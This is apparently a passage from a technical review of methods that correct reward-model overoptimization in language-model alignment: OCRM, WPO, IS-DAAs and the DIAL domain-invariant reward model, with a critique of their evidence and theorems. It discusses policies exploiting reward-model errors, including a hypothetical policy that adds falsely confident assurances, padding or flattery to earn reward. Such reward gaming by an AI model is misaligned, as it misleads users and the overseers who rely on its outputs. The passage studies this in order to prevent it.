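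They also tested other exponents, using two rounds of OCRM on the summarization task. The table gives their win rate for each exponent, along with the exponent's effect on two pairs whose log weights differ by 50. The win rates are for flattening without relative weights.

| Exponent | Ratio of the two weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full weights) | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | – |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 72.2% |
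| 0.01 | 1.65 | 74.3% |
| 0.0094 (mean over one answer) | 1.60 | – |
| 0.0047 (mean over both answers) | 1.27 | – |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 74.3% |
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | – |

PPO scored 64.4% in the same comparison, lower than the method scored with any of the exponents. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the exponent noticeably affects performance but that the method works with all the values they tried.

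However, the results don't show a clear trend. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the logarithms of the weights ten times as large but left the win rate unchanged, while an exponent between the two scored four points lower. Random differences between runs are a more likely explanation than medium weights being worse than both weaker and stronger ones, and in that case the experiment cannot detect what the weights contribute. An exponent of 0 would have been the most informative value to test, because it retrains the reward model without weighting and keeps the rest of the method.

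### Separating the weights from the rest of the method

OCRM changes three things after each round: the reward model, the reference model in the KL penalty, and the value function together with the optimizer. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately in an ablation to see which ones matter, using Pythia 1B on the summarization task with one random seed.

| Variant | Reward model | KL reference | Value function and optimizer | Win rate |
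|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | Fixed | Kept | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | Original | Fixed | Reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | Original | Updated | Kept | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | Reweighted | Updated | Reset | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | Reweighted | Updated | Reset | 71.7% |

Updating the reference model without changing the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. Two rounds of the full method raised it by 9.0 points and three rounds by 12.1, so updating the reference model alone achieved 88% of the two-round gain, or 65% of the three-round gain.

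That leaves between 1.1 and 4.2 points for everything else. This remainder can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the full method also resets the value function, which may help more once the reference model has changed, and switches to a newly trained reward model. A new reward model could help even without weights. By the end of a round, the policy has learned to exploit errors in the old one. A second model trained on the same pairs, but with a different random initialization, would probably make some different errors, so some of the policy's exploits would no longer increase its reward.

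The remainder is also small compared with the noise. In the three-seed experiment, the standard deviation for PPO and OCRM was between 1.7 and 2.9 points. Those runs also differed in their SFT models and data, so runs that share both should vary less. But the exponents in the previous table gave win rates more than four points apart with no sensible pattern, which suggests the variation is still considerable.

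Ackermann and colleagues read the ablation more favorably. Neither partial method performed as well as the full one, and the third round added to the gain. To test whether OCRM works only because updating the reference weakens the KL penalty, they also ran ordinary PPO with penalties of different strengths. Lowering the penalty from the default of 0.05 to 0.03 improved PPO, but no strength matched OCRM, even though they had not tuned OCRM's penalty. This is a good argument for the method as a whole, but it does not help separate the effect of the weights from that of the reference reset, because OCRM includes both.

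Later results with reference resets are mixed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used resets with GRPO and a single unweighted reward model, on the same summarization task and gold model. With Pythia 1B, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, compared with 73.6% for OCRM. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the later runs used a tuned KL penalty and a different training algorithm. Still, they show that a policy can do at least this well without correcting its reward model.

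With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by contrast, resets did not raise the win rate, which was 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them. OCRM had raised the same model's win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%. This is the best evidence that OCRM does more than reset the reference, but it relies on comparing single runs across two papers. The extra benefit could come from the weights, the retrained reward model or the value function. Running OCRM on this model with an exponent of 0 would show whether the weights are responsible.

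The direct way to test the weights would be to check whether the retrained reward model agrees with the gold model more often than an unweighted one does on the current policy's responses, as the theory predicts. Ackermann and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy in the two-dimensional task, but for the language models they reported only how well the final policies did.

### The need for the SFT policy's probabilities

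Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that OCRM requires the SFT policy's probability for every response in the preference data, which rules out public datasets from unknown models. They suggest extending the method to preference data from other policies. Developers who knew every model that contributed responses could in principle replace the SFT policy's probability with the average probability under those models, weighted by each model's share of the data.

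This limitation matters more when the weights have a larger effect. With an exponent of 0.001, an error of 50 in the logarithm of a pair's raw weight would change its final weight by only about 5%, so a rough estimate of the SFT policy's probabilities would work almost as well as the exact values. Accurate probabilities would matter with exponents close to 1, but the variance would then make the method unusable for all but the shortest responses.

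## Importance weights in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to reweight, so any importance weights have to go into the policy's loss. Weighted preference optimization (WPO, 2024) weights each preference pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses. IS-DAAs, a 2025 method, uses the density ratio. Both did better than DPO in most of their developers' tests, but there are reasons to doubt that correcting the distribution shift caused the improvement.

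### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss. They trained with each method at seven values of $\beta$. They plotted GPT-4's judgement of the summaries against the KL divergence from the reference model, because these methods have no proxy score to compare with a gold score.

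The win rate rose and then fell, as it does in reinforcement learning. With a small $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't have caused the decline. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer who tracked only those metrics could miss the decline.

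The preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, and the policy can shift probability to responses that nobody has compared, as in the three-response example from Song and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this effect in a small simulation with a single preference pair. Under all three methods, both responses in the pair became less likely and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

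### Where the weight goes

With a weight $w$ on each pair, the DPO loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\,w(x,y_w,y_l)\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Ordinary DPO sets every importance weight to 1. OCRM calculates its weights once per round, but in importance-weighted DPO they can change with every update because they depend on the policy being trained. Each update therefore treats the weights as constants. Otherwise, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, training could reduce the loss by changing the importance weights.

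Importance weights can matter even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses in which DPO learns the right reward, the opposite one, or nothing, depending on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. DPO is misspecified in this case, so there is an error for importance weighting to correct.

### Weighted preference optimization

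*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each preference pair in DPO by $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. The reasoning is that if the current policy generated pairs of responses indefinitely, and DPO were run only on those found in the preference dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to this product.

For whole responses the product is tiny and varies enormously. They therefore replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

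$$w(x,y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

For a 200-token response, length normalization is the same as flattening the importance weight with an exponent of 0.005. This keeps the variance low, but *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that it also changes which distribution the weighted loss represents.

On prompts where the policy is uncertain, even its own responses would get low weights, so Zhou and colleagues also divide each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this average is 0.38, and the adjusted values are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. Responses typical of the policy then get weights near 1 whether its uncertainty is high or low.

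The WPO experiments used two models and two datasets. The first dataset, UltraFeedback, is public and contains responses from other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The second, a "hybrid" dataset, combines responses from the SFT model itself and GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length and averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

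| Model | Preference pairs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 20.6% (0.7) | 24.4% (1.4) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.2% (0.5) | 33.8% (1.3) |
| Mistral 7B | Hybrid | 37.9% (1.2) | 42.0% (1.7) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Hybrid | 44.2% (1.2) | 45.8% (1.3) |

The weights added between 1.6 and 5.6 points. Changing the data added 16 or 17 points to DPO, although GPT-4 Turbo's answers and labels also contributed to the gain from the hybrid pairs. In 2024 the best WPO model, based on Gemma 2 9B, scored 76.7%, which Zhou and colleagues called a new record. Much of that score was due to the base model and the separate reward model that chose its training pairs.

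Much of WPO's gain depended on the adjustment for prompts on which the model has low confidence. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, WPO reached 22.0% without this adjustment, so the plain weights accounted for 1.4 of the 3.8 points gained.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that the weights correct a distribution shift. A density ratio for a pair needs a factor for each response, yet weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred response alone did worse than unweighted DPO in most settings. Perhaps weighting helps because it puts less emphasis on lowering the probability of responses that the policy would rarely write anyway.

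### The missing denominator

Ackermann and colleagues object that the policy's probability for a response isn't an importance weight. The correct weight is that probability divided by the response's probability under the SFT policy. Omitting the denominator is harmless only if the SFT policy was uniform, writing every possible response equally often. The thought experiment behind WPO would work if the dataset listed every possible pair once, but a real dataset is a sample in which responses that the SFT policy favors already appear more often.

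Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B, and C, and that some pairs compare A with C while others compare B with C. During training, A's probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20, B's has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, and C's has risen from 0.59 to 0.75. Since C appears in both kinds of pair, its factor cancels when we compare their importance weights.

| Weighting | Factor for A | Factor for B | Total influence of A pairs to B pairs |
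|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Policy probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 160 to 1 |
| Density ratio | 0.5 | 5 | 4 to 1 |

Weighting by the policy's probability makes each A pair count four times as much as a B pair, while weighting by the density ratio makes each B pair count ten times as much as an A pair. The current policy would generate four A pairs for every B pair, and the density ratio recovers this proportion exactly. Weighting by the policy's probability moves the data further from it than no weighting does, because it favors responses that are likely under both the old and the current policy.

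In practice, length normalization hides most of this error. If A and B were each 50 tokens long, their factors would be 0.97 and 0.94, and the total influence would be about 41 to 1. The weights would then do little harm but also correct nothing.

WPO had mixed results against DPO in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. WPO was ahead on three of the four summarization models, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, and behind by 0.3 points on the fourth. It was also behind on both chatbot models, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. Only the 3.3-point gain is an average over several runs.

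These experiments also put WPO at a disadvantage, since the SFT policy had generated all the pairs and the correct denominator of the importance weights was therefore available. Ackermann and colleagues concede that assuming a uniform policy may be reasonable when the model that generated the data is unavailable, as is often the case with public datasets.

### Using the density ratio

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) restore the reference model's probabilities to the denominator. Their method, IS-DAAs, weights each pair by the same density ratio that OCRM uses for reward models, but clips the ratio at a threshold $\epsilon$ instead of flattening it. (The paper's formula takes the larger of the ratio and $\epsilon$, but its abstract describes a cap.) The best threshold they tried was $\log\epsilon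 = 1$, which caps each pair's weight at about 2.7. The weight has no lower limit, so a pair that the policy has become very unlikely to write counts for almost nothing.

The argument for IS-DAAs concerns the KL penalty that DPO leaves implicit. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that rewards ranking the pairs correctly and a term that penalizes the squared difference between the two log probability ratios. If the current policy had generated the pairs, the gradient of the squared term would be proportional to that of the KL divergence, so DPO would constrain the policy much as PPO does. This stops being true as the policy moves away from the one that generated the pairs. In a simulated choice among four actions, the gradient of the squared term sometimes opposed that of the KL penalty when $\beta$ was small, while the gradient of the weighted version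 stayed closely aligned with it at every $\beta$. Unlike HyPO, which addresses the same weakness, IS-DAAs needs no new responses.

In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They made two passes through the data at three values of $\beta$, with three random seeds. They compared IS-DPO, the DPO version of their method, with DPO and three regularized variants. RPO adds a supervised fine-tuning loss, Length-DPO penalizes long responses, and $\chi$PO adds a chi-squared penalty.

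With the weakest regularization, $\beta = 0.01$, DPO, RPO and Length-DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as their KL divergence grew. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence, and $\chi$PO also avoided the decline. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO instead moved further from the reference model than the other methods and had a higher win rate. With the best clipping threshold, it won about 92% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries.

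IS-DPO tended to stop at a KL divergence of around 30 (whose square root is about 5.5). Nguyen and colleagues explain that the ratios shrink as training goes on, so fewer and fewer pairs contribute to the updates. They compare this to early stopping, but without the need for evaluation data.

The density ratio between the policy and the reference model always averages exactly 1 over everything the reference model might write. If the reference model wrote the data and the average ratio falls well below 1, much of the policy's probability has moved to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The weighted loss then no longer estimates the loss on the policy's own pairs, as it was meant to. Instead, the method mainly slows further changes to the policy, which is still useful. Nguyen and colleagues make a related point about responses that the reference model could never write, and call the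 resulting bias "a blessing in disguise".

### Results on dialogue

Nguyen and colleagues also trained the same model for dialogue, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, they measured how often a reward model and a GPT-4 model rated the trained model's answers above the dataset's preferred ones. For the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench evaluations, they trained on UltraFeedback.

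| Method | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO by about three points on the Anthropic data under both judges, although the judges' results for Length-DPO differed sharply. Results varied by less than a point across seeds, but the GPT-4 comparison used only 256 prompts, so another set of prompts could give a noticeably different gap. The other gains over DPO are tiny. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain amounts to about four more wins in 805, and $\chi$PO did better. On MT-Bench, it is 0.05, and Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for identical answers could vary by up to 0.1.

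The denominator is also a problem, because the proof that the unclipped weights are unbiased assumes that the reference model generated the pairs. Both datasets are older than Llama 3.2, so it cannot have generated them. For the Anthropic data, Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the data but does not make the ratio exact. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same step before DPO, without any weights, and reports more stable training. The summarization results are therefore the better evidence for IS-DPO. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare IS-DPO with WPO.

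### Related methods

Methods of this kind seem to need clipping. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested density ratios in GRPO on responses up to 32 policy updates old. Clipped ratios did much better than unclipped ones, which on one of the two seeds did worse than ignoring the age of the data. These ratios corrected reinforcement learning updates rather than a preference loss, but very large ratios are a danger in both.

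Some methods with "importance" or "density ratio" in their names do not reweight preference pairs for policy drift. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) weights individual tokens, using two contrasting language models to estimate which matter most. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) makes a density ratio the training objective. It treats the reference model's responses as a mixture of preferred and dispreferred ones, and trains the policy to match the preferred part.

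*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds information about responses outside the preference pairs, which weighting the existing pairs cannot do. It uses the response that the reference model would give to each prompt, which DPO ignores if it isn't in a pair. The method makes that response less likely whenever the policy still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one.

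### Errors in the labels

WPO and IS-DAAs change the loss that trains the policy, which in DPO also changes the implicit reward. They do not correct errors in a separate reward model, such as one that scores responses for PPO or labels pairs for DPO.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with a form of DPO on labels from a weaker model, weighting each pair by the weaker model's confidence. Results got worse when the old pairs were replaced with fresh ones from the current policy, which is the data that importance weights try to approximate. The paper attributes this to the labelling model, which had learned from the old distribution and fitted the policy's new responses less and less well. Density ratios would give the most weight to the old pairs that most resemble those new responses, and so could amplify any labelling errors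 in those pairs.

WPO and IS-DAAs also qualify the claim by Ackermann and colleagues that nobody had investigated adaptation methods for overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues described WPO, which had appeared a year earlier, as the work closest to their own. WPO has the form of importance weighting but doesn't use the density ratio, and its benchmarks compare finished models, so they don't show whether it prevents a decline during training. IS-DAAs, from the same year as OCRM, explicitly applies a standard adaptation method to overoptimization, though in a setting with no separate reward model to correct.

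## Domain-invariant reward models

Importance weighting changes how much each training example counts. The other main family of adaptation methods instead changes the model's inputs, replacing them with features on which the training data (the source) and the data in use (the target) look alike. These methods then fit the labels to those features using the source alone. They need no density ratios, so long responses do not cause exploding weights. They do need unlabelled examples from the target, but developers can sample as many as they want from the policy.

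Wu and Choudhury applied this approach to reward models in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (January 2025). In one small experiment, they used it to adapt a reward model to a changing policy during PPO, and the policy improved faster. However, a reward model that does not distinguish new responses from old ones may also miss changes that make the new ones better or worse.

### A bound with three terms

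A spam filter trained on some people's email may work badly for a new user, whose email is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when such a classifier can be expected to work. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they proved that

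$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ depends on the class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs. It doesn't measure differences that no classifier in the class can detect, so it can be small even where the density ratio is infinite.

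The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The fraction of the target on which they disagree is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ larger than the same fraction of the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

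Developers can measure the source error with the labels they have, and they can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell source from target. The joint error is harder to measure because it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that if the joint error is large, no classifier does well on both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

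### Training features to fool a classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the first two terms of the bound into a training method. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, a label predictor guesses the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier guesses whether the input came from the source or the target. With $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the parameters of the three parts, training looks for

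$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \mu\, L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its own loss, and the feature extractor to raise that loss while keeping the label loss low. The constant $\mu$ sets the balance between the extractor's two objectives. In practice, this can be done with one extra layer between the extractor and the domain classifier, which leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass.

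In a demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes, the target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while the adversarial network classified all of them correctly without training on any target labels.

The method does not control the joint error. Ganin and colleagues keep that term in their version of the bound and note that the target error can be low only if the joint error is low. But the joint error now depends on the features, which change during training.

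### When aligned features match the wrong classes

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a simple case in which this fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $0$ and are labeled 1 if they are above $-\tfrac12$. Target inputs are spread evenly between $1$ and $2$ and are labeled 1 if they are below $1\tfrac12$. The rule "label 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $1\tfrac12$" is correct for every input in both domains, so the joint error is zero.

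Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A classifier that labels every source example correctly therefore mislabels every target example, and the joint error has risen from 0 to 1.

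The original problem was pure covariate shift, since one rule gave the correct label for every input. With the learned features, the same representation has different labels in the two domains. Policy drift with fixed preferences is also covariate shift, but that doesn't prevent the same problem once a reward model starts learning features that hide the drift.

Another difficulty arises when the labels are not equally common in the two domains. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. Suppose half of the source responses are good and 90% of the target responses are. A classifier that is perfect on the source will call half of the target responses good, so it must be wrong about at least 40% of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind,

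$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{features})\big)^2$$

where $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which runs from 0 to 1. The bound holds when the labels differ more than the features do. It is loose (about 7% in this example), but it applies to any method that learns invariant features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimize source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

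Zhao and colleagues also saw this problem in practice. When they applied adversarial training to three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the learned features may predict labels better on the source than on the target even when the problem is solvable. Developers without target labels would not see either failure.

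### DIAL: a reward model with two heads

Wu and Choudhury's method, Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL), needs labelled preference pairs from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. A language model, Gemma 2B in most of the experiments, turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Two small output heads take this embedding as input. The reward head scores the response, and the critic head helps measure how far apart the source and target embeddings are.

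The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) introduced this variant of adversarial training because a domain classifier that separates the domains perfectly gives the feature extractor almost no gradient to learn from, while the Wasserstein distance still provides a useful one. On 12 transfers between types of Amazon product review, the method averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the method of Ganin and colleagues and 77.8% without adaptation.

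Nobody can compute the distance directly for large sets of embeddings, but it has an equivalent form that a network can approximate:

$$W_1(S,T) = \max_{c}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{S}[c(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[c(z)]$$

Here $z$ is an embedding, and $c$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. DIAL uses its critic as $c$. A gradient penalty, $(\lVert\nabla c\rVert - 1)^2$, keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at the source and target embeddings and at random points between them. Without a limit on the slope, scaling up the critic's output could make the difference arbitrarily large.

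Each training step takes a batch of labelled source pairs and unlabelled target responses, and then:

1. freezes the language model and trains the critic to increase the difference between its average source and target outputs, minus the gradient penalty;
2. freezes the critic and trains the language model to reduce that difference;
3. trains the language model and the reward head on the source pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

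The second step pulls the source and target embeddings together, and the third pushes preferred and rejected source responses apart. Wu and Choudhury hope that preferred target responses will end up among the preferred source responses, although the training loss doesn't require it.

### The missing joint error

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound that has only two terms. They define the error $\epsilon$ of a reward model $r$ as the average of $\sigma(r(\text{loser}) - r(\text{winner}))$, where the true reward decides which response wins. If $r$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, they state that

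$$\epsilon_T(r) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(S,T)$$

The theorem is false as stated. It places no condition on the true reward and has no joint-error term, so if it were correct, the failure described by Zhao and colleagues could not happen to a smooth reward model.

Suppose a task limits answers to 300 words, and people prefer the longer of two answers unless it breaks the limit. A reward model gives one point per 100 words, so $K = 1$ when distance is measured in hundreds of words. Every source pair compares an answer of 200 words with one of 300. The reward model agrees with people, and its error is $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. Every target pair compares an answer of 210 words with one of 310. The longer answer breaks the limit, so people prefer the shorter one, and the error is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. Each answer is only 10 words longer than in the source pairs, so the Wasserstein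 distance is 0.1 and, by the theorem, the error would be at most 0.32.

The proof incorrectly treats the error as a smooth function of the two responses. The error also depends on which response people prefer, and that can flip abruptly. Requiring the true reward to change gradually would not prevent this, because the preference still flips wherever the two responses' rewards cross.

Shen and colleagues had earlier proved a two-term bound on the disagreement between two functions from the same smooth class. To bound the error against the true labels, which may not belong to that class, they added the joint error as a third term. DIAL's theorem is also stated as a bound on the error against the true labels, but it omits the joint error.

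The theorem also measures the distance between the source and target prompts and responses themselves, which training cannot change. DIAL instead reduces the distance between their embeddings. Any guarantee about embeddings needs to include the joint error, since an embedding can place a good target response next to a bad source response. DIAL may still work in practice, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

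### Four tests on new domains

Wu and Choudhury first tested DIAL on domain shifts without training a policy. They compared it with a reward model trained only on the source pairs and an "oracle" trained on target labels that DIAL did not use. The table gives averages over the datasets in each test, using accuracy for the first three tests and Spearman's rank correlation with human scores for the last.

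| Source | Target | Source only | DIAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Answers rewritten in formal English | Original Reddit answers | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| 10 labelled safety examples | The full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Fragments of student essays | Whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

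In the translation test, DIAL did as well as the oracle even though it had no labels in the target language. For one language pair, Korean and English, plots of the embeddings show preferred answers in both languages grouping together, which suggests that DIAL worked as intended.

DIAL did much worse on the essay test, closing only about 14% of the gap to the oracle. A simpler baseline, which adds a loss for imitating the preferred source responses, had a slightly higher rank correlation of 0.562. DIAL had a higher Pearson correlation, 0.577 to 0.567, but both differences are within the variation between runs. Wu and Choudhury suggest that fragments of up to 100 words and essays of up to 600 are too different to align easily.

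Another reason may be that the source and target have about the same proportion of good responses, which favors invariant features. In the first two tests, one domain is a translation or rewriting of the other, and in the third, the labelled examples come from the target dataset itself. Nothing guarantees similar proportions for essays and fragments. They are even less likely for a policy in training, because training is meant to make good responses more common.

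### Adapting the reward model during PPO

Wu and Choudhury then turned to policy drift, treating the old preference data as the source and the policy's latest responses as the target.

The test used XSTest, a set of prompts that checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that merely sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The policy, an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 227 of these prompts. Ordinary PPO used one fixed reward model throughout. The DIAL version started from the same reward model and repeated four steps for 20 epochs (passes through the prompts):

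1. train the policy with PPO for one epoch;
2. have the policy write one response to each training prompt;
3. adapt the reward model with DIAL, using the old labelled pairs and these new unlabelled responses;
4. return to PPO with the adapted reward model.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, stood in for the true reward. It classified each response as compliance or refusal, and the response counted as correct if this label matched the behavior XSTest prescribes for the prompt. Wu and Choudhury chose the task because this classification is fairly objective.

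The results are curves averaged over three seeds, with no table of values. During training, the true reward rose faster with DIAL than with the fixed reward model. The policy trained with DIAL also did better on held-out prompts. Both versions took the same number of PPO steps, but DIAL needed extra computation to retrain the reward model.

This directly applies a standard adaptation method to policy drift, and it appeared six months before Ackermann and colleagues described a gap in the literature. Their claim therefore needs at least some qualification. How much depends on what the experiment shows about overoptimization, and its evidence on that is rather thin.

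Wu and Choudhury report faster learning and better final performance, but they do not report that their method prevented a decline. They do not compare the learned reward with the true one, measure the KL divergence, or report whether the adapted reward model judged the policy's responses more accurately, as the theory predicts. The run was also short. With one response per prompt in each epoch, 20 epochs come to about 4,500 responses, a small fraction of the number Ackermann and colleagues used.

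The comparison does not show what caused the improvement. DIAL's adaptation step includes more training on the old preference pairs, so the reward model would have changed after every epoch even without the critic. As with OCRM, a reward model that keeps changing may be harder to exploit for reasons unrelated to the correction. Running the same loop without the critic would separate the two effects. The learning rates also differed, because Wu and Choudhury halved them every five epochs in the DIAL runs to keep training stable. This is probably not the explanation, since the same schedule did not help ordinary PPO when they tried it.

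The true reward also measures only whether the policy complied or refused, so complying with a harmless request would count as correct even if the answer were useless. Many familiar forms of exploitation, such as padding or flattery, would not lower the score.

### Could alignment hide exploitation?

A trained policy's responses differ from the old ones both in real improvements and in features that the reward model overrates. DIAL trains the embeddings to remove these differences, and without labels it cannot distinguish the improvements from the overrated features.

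Suppose the policy has learned to end every answer with a confident assurance that the answer is correct, because the reward model scores confidence too highly. Few of the old responses end this way, so the critic can use the assurance to tell old responses from new ones, and DIAL will train the language model to remove it from the embedding. If that succeeds, the assurance no longer earns extra reward, and training stops encouraging the policy to write it. This is the best case for the method, and it may partly explain the XSTest result.

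But removing a feature can only make the reward model ignore it, not penalize it. If the assurances are often false, people would mark the answers down, but a reward model that cannot detect the assurances could not. And if the policy has changed mainly by getting more facts right, hiding that change would also remove the reward for accuracy.

The preference loss gives some protection, because the embedding has to keep whatever it needs to predict preferences in the old pairs. But exploited features often help predict those preferences too. If longer answers won in the old data, the preference loss favors keeping length in the embedding, while the domain loss pushes the embedding to drop it because the policy's answers have become longer. The outcome depends on the relative weights of the two losses, not on whether the extra length is useful.

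The argument about label proportions applies here too. DIAL's source batches always contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses. If the embeddings matched perfectly, the policy's responses would receive the same spread of scores as this even mixture, even if nearly all of them were now good. The policy would then learn from meaningless score differences between equally good responses. The domain loss had a weight of only 0.01 in the experiments, so the match was probably far from perfect, which limits both the harm and the correction.

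Wu and Choudhury recognize a version of this problem. In one of their tests, a reward model has to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to the same category. A model trained only on lists where those four are fruit tends to learn "not a fruit" instead of "different from the others". DIAL raised average accuracy across 20 transfers between categories from 0.318 to 0.559, where guessing would give 0.2.

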